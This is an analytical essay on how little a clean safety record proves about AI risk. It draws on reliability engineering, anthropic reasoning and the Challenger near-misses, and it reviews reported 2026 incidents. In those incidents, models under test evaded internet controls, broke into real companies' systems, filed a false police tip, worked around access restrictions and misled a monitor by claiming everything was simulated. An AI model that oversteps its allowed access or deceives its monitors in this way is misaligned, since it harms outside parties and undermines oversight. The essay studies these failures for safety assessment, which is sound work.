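If the risk of failure is constant and an observer has no evidence beyond a failure-free period, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is only one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch the system run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, eight years without an AI catastrophe would justify only even odds of eight more. This isn't a serious forecast, because people do know other things about AI and the risk is unlikely to be constant, but it shows how little the passage of time adds to confidence in safety.

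Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

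Many people use a popular AI model at once, so its hours of use add up much faster than an aircraft computer's. Those hours help rule out flaws that turn up at random, but they help much less with a flaw that all copies share if its trigger is absent everywhere the model is used.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, removing faults made the average time between failures about 3.7 times as long, but this took nearly 12 times as much total testing. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones take ever longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Iterative deployment is similarly more likely to find problems that users meet often.

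Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli show how a clean record could make this assumption look safer than it is. Suppose joint failures occur once in ten million hours, about 300 times as often as independence implies. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

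Developers who layer safeguards on an AI model face the same difficulty. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their failures are independent, only one request in a million gets past both. But a test with 10,000 dangerous requests and no joint failure establishes only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 get past both, a limit 300 times higher than one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure would rest almost entirely on the assumption of independence, which might be wrong because a single clever jailbreak might defeat both layers.

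Extremely reliable software may still be possible. The Bell telephone system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could justify confidence in such reliability until many copies had been in use for a long time. A manufacturer's good history with its development method adds only a little confidence. By Laplace's rule, after ten successful products out of ten, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, assuming it resembles the old ones.

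In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that this basic message was still valid two decades later. They said they had not set a single numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate enormous numbers of tests, so engineers had to worry less about the number of tests and more about whether the simulation was realistic and the program that marked the results was right. AI developers are in much the same position. They can easily generate a million test conversations, but they may not know whether the model can detect that it is being tested, or whether the grader recognises a dangerous answer.

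### When a new system replaces an old one

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) is the work closest to the question of successive AI models. It covers the replacement of a system that has run for years, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, with a new one that its makers believe is better. The new system does the same job in the same plant, and engineers measure each system by its probability of failing when it is needed.

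Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires a starting probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could defend. In the conservative version, assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 99% sure the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. They then consider every full set of starting probabilities that fits these statements, and use the one that gives the worst result for the new system.

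The record of the old system enters through two numbers. One is how sure the assessor is that the old system was good. The other, which the paper calls c, is the probability that the new system is no worse than the old. If an assessor is 99% sure of the old system and sets c at 90%, there is at least an 89% chance that the old system is within its limit and the new one is no worse. In the other 11% of cases, the new system might fail every time, so the worst-case expected failure probability is

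0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 11%.

The old system's excellent record, together with considerable confidence in the new design, therefore guarantees very little until someone tests the new system.

| Belief about the old system | Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% sure it fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 0 | 11% |
| The same | 10 | 0.5% |
| The same | 1,000 | 0.104% |
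| The same | 10,000 | 0.100% |
| The same, and a 50% chance that it never fails | 1,000 | 0.036% |
| The same, and a 50% chance that it never fails | 10,000 | 0.0037% |

These figures all use a c of 90%. The first 1,000 clean tests bring the worst case down from 11% to about 0.1%, but the next 9,000 barely change it. The assessor has said only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is probably no worse. The new system might therefore fail once in 1,000 demands, and a pessimist can keep believing this after any number of clean tests. To get the worst case well below 0.1%, the assessor needs a reason to think the old system may have been much better than its limit. In the last two rows, that reason is evidence that the old system may have no faults.

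Littlewood and colleagues also found a problem for anyone who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. Starting with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one, and then updating them as clean tests come in, can be too optimistic, even though it seems cautious.

Improving a system can make its remaining faults harder to detect. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an old system has a 50% chance of never failing and a 50% chance of failing 10% of the time. The new system has the same 50% chance of being perfect, but its makers have improved the bad case so that it fails only 1% of the time. After the new system passes 50 tests, an assessor who still assumed the old failure rates would estimate its failure probability at about 0.05%, because a system that fails 10% of the time would almost certainly have failed by then. The correct figure is about 0.38%,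 seven times higher, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50 tests.

In one of the paper's examples, the conservative estimate after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6 failures per 100,000 demands, while the apparently cautious shortcut gives about 0.9. AI developers could make the same mistake if better training removes a model's obvious misbehaviour and leaves a rarer kind. A clean test of the new model would then be weaker evidence of safety than a clean test of its predecessor.

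The choice of c makes a large difference. If the old system's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000 and c is 90%, an assessor needs 100,000 clean tests to reach a worst-case expectation of 1.14 failures per 10,000 demands. A standard calculation that ignores the old system needs only about 40,000 to claim a rate below that figure with 99% confidence. When c is 100%, the old record helps, and 100,000 tests support a claim that would otherwise take 175,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods make slightly different kinds of claim, but it shows that a good predecessor helps much less when there is even a 10% doubt that the successor is as good.

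Littlewood and colleagues used illustrative numbers and knew of no case in which anyone had quantified c. They do describe evidence that could support a high value. If engineers add a monitor to an existing system and change nothing else, the new system is very probably better at avoiding the failures the monitor is designed to detect. Even then, c might be less than 100%, because the monitor could introduce a new fault.

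For AI, this supports a high c when a developer adds a filter to an unchanged model. A high c is much harder to defend for a new model with greater abilities, which people will use for harder work with less supervision. The calculation assumed that the job and the environment stay the same, but here both change. Engineers made this kind of mistake when they reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would put no greater demands on it. If an assessor thinks the new model is as likely as not to be more dangerous than the old one, c is 50%, and the worst case before testing rises from 11% to 51%.

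Conservative inference is useful for checking more optimistic arguments, although it is deliberately pessimistic and no developer could run a company on its worst cases alone. A developer who says that the last model's record makes the next one safe can work out how high c would have to be for that to follow, and then give reasons to believe that c is that high.

### The anthropic shadow

A record might also look too good because some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

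In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability P of occurring in some past period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Given that people exist today, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 50% and the probability that humanity would survive it, Q, is 10%. People alive today would then have only a 1 in 11 chance of finding such a catastrophe in their past. If they took that as the true probability, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

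Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors are likely to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, because people are more likely to be around in a world with few of them. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose that one supervolcano erupted in 11 periods and life survived, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. We can compare a low eruption rate of 1 in 11 per period with a high rate of 1 in 2.

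| Evidence | How strongly it favours one rate over the other |
|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
| Both together | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow, a real effect that the first row outweighs. The combined figure is the same as if we had ignored survival and counted eruptions, as we would count heads to test whether a coin is fair, so the 10% survival rate makes no difference.

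Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. Jill would have seen a fatal eruption if there had been one, so no anthropic shadow affects her record. She and Jack, a human living at the same time, know the same facts about the Earth's history. Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions just because Jack could not have observed his own extinction.

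An analogy to a fishing net with six-inch holes makes the anthropic shadow persuasive. Someone who catches only large fish with this net learns little about how many small fish are in the pond, because the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If an expert had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. Humanity's survival is more like the second net, because whether people are here to look depends on how dangerous the world has been.

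Thomas's argument relies on the premise that people should be 50% confident that a coin they know is fair will land heads, even if the result will determine how many people ever live. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they are among those who ever live, and some theories contradict this premise. Thomas expects it to be controversial, but it seems reasonable, since the alternative would make ordinary judgements about chance depend on guesses about future populations. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejected the correction, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

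### Whether the shadow affects AI releases

The dispute makes no practical difference for most of the AI catastrophes that people fear. An engineered epidemic that killed ten million people would leave billions of witnesses. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, people would underestimate the risk of a catastrophe by only about 1% if humanity had a 99% chance of surviving it. The anthropic shadow could hide many past events only if they were likely to kill everyone. Ćirković and colleagues developed the idea mainly for natural hazards with a long geological record, and they note that it is generally hard to learn about man-made hazards from such a record.

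On Thomas's view, twenty releases without human extinction are ordinary evidence, which bounds the risk of extinction per release at 14% with 95% confidence. On the opposing view, they are no evidence at all, because no one would survive to observe an extinction. The record isn't reassuring on either view, and the small sample is enough to explain why it shows so little, even without the point about survivors.

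Thomas's reasoning supports some claims about extinction, but those claims rest on a much longer record. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which he reports is about a million times more likely if the natural risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000 a year.

Particle colliders offer an even better contrast with AI. Some people feared that a collider could set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at energies far above those of any planned machine. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody would be here if the disaster had happened. If Thomas is right, the Earth's survival is good evidence, because collisions more energetic than a collider's have already happened an enormous number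 of times. But there have been few AI releases, and the models released so far are weaker than the ones people are worried about.

A more ordinary kind of selection does affect the record. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. Developers likewise choose which models to release, partly by testing them for danger, and sometimes hold one back, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview. The record of public releases therefore consists of models that their developers judged safe enough. A clean record is some evidence that this screening works, but it can't show what would have happened without the screening.

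## Whether the record is free of incidents

Every calculation so far has started from a record with no known incidents. In the summer of 2026, several developers reviewed their logs and found incidents that nobody had noticed at the time, so the record needs checking as well as the conclusions drawn from it.

### Harms that have already happened

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his death. By October 2026 the company faced more than a dozen private suits, and eight state attorneys general had sued it that month, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built age-appropriate protections. These are allegations, but there are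 too many of them to call the record clean on harm to individual users.

The evidence of deliberate misuse is firmer, because developers find it in their own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. Some users attempted research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful, according to WDBO, a radio station in Orlando. These attempts weaken one explanation for the absence of an AI-assisted biological attack, which is that nobody has tried to use a model for dangerous biological work.

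Things have gone wrong with AI models, though none is known to have caused mass casualties or anything comparable. Events in which a model takes a serious unauthorised action that does limited damage matter a great deal to the argument. They are warning signs to look for before releasing a stronger model, just as a careful doctor looks for milder symptoms before raising a dose. Optimists who point to a lack of warning signs are claiming that such events haven't happened, but many are easy to miss.

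### Incidents that nobody notices

The rule of three, which puts the highest plausible risk at about 3/n after n harmless trials, works only if observers notice every harm. Let d be the probability that somebody notices an incident and connects it with the model. The probability that a trial produces a known incident is then p × d, and the calculation becomes:

(1 − pd)^n = 0.05

pd ≈ 3/n

p ≈ 3/(nd).

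If people notice only one incident in four, the same clean record leaves room for four times the risk.

| Share of incidents noticed (d) | Highest plausible risk per release after 20 clean releases | Highest plausible risk per trial after 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 56% | 1.2% |
| 10% | No limit | 3% |

If an incident has a 10% chance of being detected (d = 10%), twenty releases with no recorded incidents set no upper limit on the incident rate. Even if every release caused an incident, there would be a 12% chance that all twenty went undetected.

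d varies widely between harms. Everyone would notice an epidemic that killed a million people, but investigators might never learn that the attackers had consulted a chatbot, so d could still be well below 100%. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the only trace may be a few lines in a transcript thousands of steps long. Unless somebody reads that transcript or the computer's owner notices the break-in, d is close to zero.

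A lack of reported incidents can also be a sign of bad monitoring. Suppose someone has good independent reasons to think that each release carries a 10% risk of an incident. If observers catch 90% of incidents, the chance that twenty releases pass with none reported is only 15%. If they catch 10%, the chance is 82%. After twenty releases with no reported incidents, this person should doubt the monitoring as well as their own estimate of the risk.

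### What developers found when they looked

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected and called the incident a "warning shot".

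OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude got into a database and accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real computers. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had missed all three, and the first two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

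These figures allow a rare check on the rule of three. At the start of July, the company knew of no break-ins in those 141,006 runs. If that is treated as a clean record, the rule implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 run in 47,000 led to a break-in. The true figure was at least 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, twice that limit. (Four of the six runs repeated one test against one victim. If they count as a single event, the rate equals the limit.) The formula was sound, but nobody had been looking for break-ins, so d was close to zero and the lack of known break-ins put no upper limit on their rate.

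The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a further set of runs with internet access that it came across while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. An automated scan first picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude then read those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

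This second search is much better evidence than the original lack of reports. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and see how many turn up in the next. If the second catch includes nearly all the marked fish, it probably includes most of the unmarked ones too. The wide search found all four known incidents, which suggests that it missed few others like them.

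But four incidents are a small test of a search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, so this result rules out little more than the possibility that the search misses over half. The people who designed the search also knew about the four incidents beforehand, which made them easier to find. An AI reader can also be fooled. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the earlier incidents. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

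Outsiders found another case in a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual hacking safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search. The tests were too different to compare the rates fairly, but a behaviour that is common under particular conditions can look very rare when averaged over a hundred thousand runs.

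In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several milder ways in which Claude had overstepped on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. For instance, it had submitted sensitive forms when it should have stopped, and had worked around restrictions on data that required payment or permission. Anthropic judged that these cases had done minimal harm and were much less severe than the break-ins. They don't contradict the result of the wide search, which concerned only cases at least as bad as the original four. The number of incidents on record therefore depends on how severe an event must be to count.

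One of the milder cases shows that even a visible action can escape attention for more than 11 weeks. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the false tip in their records, marked as spam. Until then, they had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

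The number of known incidents rose sharply in the second half of 2026, but this is a poor measure of whether models were becoming more dangerous. Several of the incidents were months old and came to light because developers had begun to look for them. The known count is roughly the true count multiplied by the fraction of incidents detected, and that fraction rose in July.

For the same reason, comparing developers' published records can be unfair to the more open ones. A developer that never searches its logs, or never publishes what it finds, will appear to have a cleaner record than one that does both. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad as those in its August risk report, but he had not expected the company to disclose them all, and his opinion of it improved slightly when it did. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and found no evidence of AI agents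 hacking third parties. That result is informative because METR looked for incidents, although it described this as only an initial scan.

### How much the missed incidents matter

The date of the fourth incident is a problem for the continuity argument. The incident happened in January, and the version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 that METR reviewed is dated 11 February. That report relied partly on the premises that nobody had seen warning signs of harmful goals in earlier models, and that somebody probably would have seen any that existed. When Anthropic published it, an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems, and no one at the company knew.

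Anthropic makes several points in its defence that carry some weight. The models ran without the hacking safeguards in its public products. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. The exercise was to break into a computer. In the January case, the model attacked outsiders after it had been unable to abort the task.

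The *Sabotage Risk Report* also made the narrower claim that the model lacked coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic found no evidence in the four incidents that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinated with others or tried to cover its tracks. The premise that nobody had seen signs of such goals is still true if taken literally.

The excuse that Claude thought it was in a simulation became weaker as the company investigated further. In July the company said that the incidents seemed closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that reading and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm,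 but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

The premise that someone would have noticed is more doubtful. For about seven months, nobody noticed a model breaking into real systems, which is far more conspicuous than most signs of a bad motive.

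There is a good reply to this. A coherent goal should show itself again and again, whereas each of these incidents took between one and four runs. If observers have only a 5% chance of noticing any single bad act, they will probably miss one such act, but the chance that they notice at least one of 100 is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

Observers can therefore be poor at detecting single events but good at detecting a persistent tendency. The calculation assumes that each act gives them an independent chance to detect it. They may miss all 100 if the model tends to explain away its behaviour in the same words and the same monitor accepts them each time, or if every act happens in a place where nobody looks. Before the summer, cybersecurity tests by outside partners were such a place. Anthropic had built up its monitoring of staff's everyday use of AI agents, but it concedes that this work "missed"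 evaluations, especially third-party ones. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally had automated reviewers check only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic tested the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked all three of the incidents it had studied in depth. This is reassuring for customers, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. But because the released products have these safeguards, their good record is no guide to how the models would behave without them. A series of break-ins is the closest thing to direct evidence of that behaviour.

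The incidents also produced some encouraging evidence. Anthropic built a simulated exercise like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, and in it Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. The newer training seems to have helped, possibly because it drew on lessons from the incidents. But the rate is still high, and the newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act on the real internet.

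Before the incidents, Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder forms of the same faults, but it had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. So neither a clean audit nor a clean record covered the situation in which the model went wrong. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the higher risk rating it had adopted in August.

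### Eleven months without a filter

A record can also look free of incidents when a safeguard has failed but nobody has exploited the failure. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that these classifiers had not been running on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

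Anthropic had failed to notice the gap for most of a year. Its February 2026 *Risk Report*, published while the gap was still open, listed real-time classifiers among the company's defences against this danger, so anyone who relied on that assessment was relying on an incomplete defence. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company judged the risk to be worse once it knew about the gap.

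Nothing bad is known to have followed, but that is only weak evidence that the filter was unnecessary or that Anthropic was lucky.

The number of exchanges overstates how much evidence the gap provides, because whether someone tries to build a weapon depends on the person, and each contractor accounted for about 2,700 exchanges on average. With no known attack among 50,000 people, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 in 100,000 on the share who would carry one out. At that limit, a service with 100 million users could still have 6,000 attackers.

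Suppose that one person in a million has both the wish to make such a weapon and the skill to use good advice. There is then a 95% chance that none of the 50,000 contractors was such a person. If such a person would have a one in five chance of succeeding without the filter, the gap had about a 1% chance of leading to an attack. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the filter was needed should lower that to 49.7% after hearing that nothing happened.

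On these figures, Anthropic wasn't especially lucky, since by far the most likely result was that nothing would happen. But it had unknowingly run a 1% risk of a catastrophe, which few people would accept if they knew about it. When a harm is rare, a bad decision or a serious oversight will usually turn out fine, so outcomes are a poor way to judge how such harms are managed.

The contractors were also an unusual group because they worked for the company, directly or indirectly, and a person planning an attack has good reason to avoid a service that knows who its users are. They also had no reason to think the filter was off, and a filter that people believe is on can still deter misuse. The lack of incidents therefore doesn't show that publicly relaxing the filter would be safe, since that would remove the deterrent as well as the block.

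Eleven months without an attack is consistent with three possibilities, which a search of the contractors' conversations could distinguish. An investigator could run the filter over the conversations now and count what it would have blocked. If it would have blocked nothing dangerous, the gap is no evidence of whether the filter is needed. If there were dangerous requests and the model refused them all, its refusal training was enough without the filter, which would be a reason to consider a narrower one. If there were dangerous requests and the model answered them, the filter was necessary and the company was lucky that nobody acted on the answers.

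### How near misses come to look like successes

The Space Shuttle is the best-known case of people misreading a good record. In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers had not intended the gas to damage the rings, but after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They investigated and decided that enough rubber was left for the seal to hold, so flights continued. Engineers saw erosion again on later flights, sometimes worse, but the Shuttle returned safely each time.

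The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalization of deviance. It begins when equipment behaves in a way its design does not allow for. Engineers investigate and find a reason to accept the risk. The next flight goes well, which seems to confirm their reasoning, and they come to expect the odd behaviour. When something slightly worse happens, they compare it with the new expectation rather than the original design. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules and no single step looked reckless to them, so stricter obedience to procedure would not have been enough to save Challenger.

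Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report about this kind of reasoning. On one flight, the gas had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that the erosion "was a clue that something was wrong." He compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks under a normal load. Even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

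Feynman also found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 successful missions before the accident could not show which estimate was right, because a run that long was almost certain if the managers were right and still 79% likely if the engineers were. The programme ended in 2011, having lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

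The damage to the space shuttle's O-rings was much more informative than the safe landings, provided that someone analysed all of it. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the rubber. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above had damaged rings, while all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below did. The temperature on the morning of the launch was near freezing. To learn from near misses, people also have to record the conditions of uneventful cases.

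Psychological experiments suggest that the mistake is common. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. People who read the third version judged the manager by the result and largely ignored how close the mission had come to failing. They rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the success did, and well above the ratings from those who read about the failure.

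In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on through a dust storm or wait. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses make a given probability feel less dangerous, even when people don't revise their estimate of it. A few lucky escapes are weak evidence of safety. If each drive through a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, three safe drives in a row would still happen about 22% of the time.

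Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported in 2012 that people take fewer precautions after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and more if they see it as a disaster that almost did. The false tip in Philadelphia can accurately be described either way. The police site's records had it marked as spam and no detective received it, so one could say the existing safeguards worked. One could also say that a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. A developer that adopts only the first description will probably change less.

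OpenAI's experience in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in partly resembles the Shuttle case. In late May one of its teams saw AI agents using an unauthorized channel and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, Axios reported. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal system. The security team repaired it, and testing resumed. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

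The decision on 27 June looks like normalization, because people saw something the design did not allow for and judged it acceptable. July was different because, according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' improvised channel or understand its significance, so they could not have grown used to the warning. Vaughan found this problem at NASA too and called it structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from seeing what their colleagues know. Retraining individuals to take warnings more seriously would address normalization but not structural secrecy.

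METR handled two minor intrusions more cautiously. In March 2026, human attackers stole one of its access keys and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it classed both incidents as near misses and spent more on security, rather than treating the failed attempt in May as proof that its defences were good enough.

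A long quiet period also makes reviewers worse at spotting trouble. Anthropic has remarked that reviewers who rarely find anything malicious grow less careful. Experiments on visual search show that such an effect can be large. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people looking for tools in simulated baggage scans missed 7% of them when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. A good record can thus reduce d, which makes the record look better than it is.

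Something similar may have happened in Anthropic's checks on its training exercises. Automated monitors flagged some exercises as faulty, for example because a model could earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms. The flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have, and Anthropic suspects that shortcomings in these checks contributed to the summer's incidents. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

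Even a careful investigator can mistake a near miss for a success. In one of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July, an internal research model stopped unprompted after identifying the systems it had broken into as a real company's. Anthropic counted this among its reasons for "cautious optimism", since the newest of the three models had behaved best. When Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. AI developers can repeat a situation many times with fairly little compute, whereas NASA's engineers could not fly the same mission a hundred times to see how often the seals held. The share of reruns that end badly is a far better guide to the danger than the single original outcome.

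## Whether stronger models differ in kind from weaker ones

Even a developer that had found every incident in its logs would have to judge how well its old models' behaviour predicts that of a more capable model. Sceptics tend to say that a much stronger model may differ in kind from its predecessors, and optimists that it differs only in degree. Both can be right about the same model, because when an ability improves by a few percentage points, a task that depends on it can go from nearly impossible to routine.

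### How steady progress crosses a sharp line

If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | The same, with one retry allowed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

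If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 95%, an improvement of less than a fifth, makes it 31 times as likely to finish. Someone who watched the 80% model make 50 attempts would have a 56% chance of seeing it fail every time. They might conclude that the task was beyond AI, even though the 95% model would finish it in more than a third of its attempts.

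The last column assumes that the model can detect a failed step and retry it once. For the weakest model, this helps more than raising its success rate per step from 80% to 95%.

In real tasks, a model that misreads the situation at step 3 will probably get later steps wrong too. If one step is very hard and the other 19 are trivial, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting through the hard step, and there is no sharp rise. The arithmetic best fits long chains of moderately difficult steps, and many cyberattacks are roughly like that.

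In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including some arithmetic, on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted them. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer behaves like the 20-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

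That is a good reason to think developers can predict many jumps. It is less reassuring about harm, because some harms are all or nothing too. For example, a 20-step attack usually fails if one step goes wrong.

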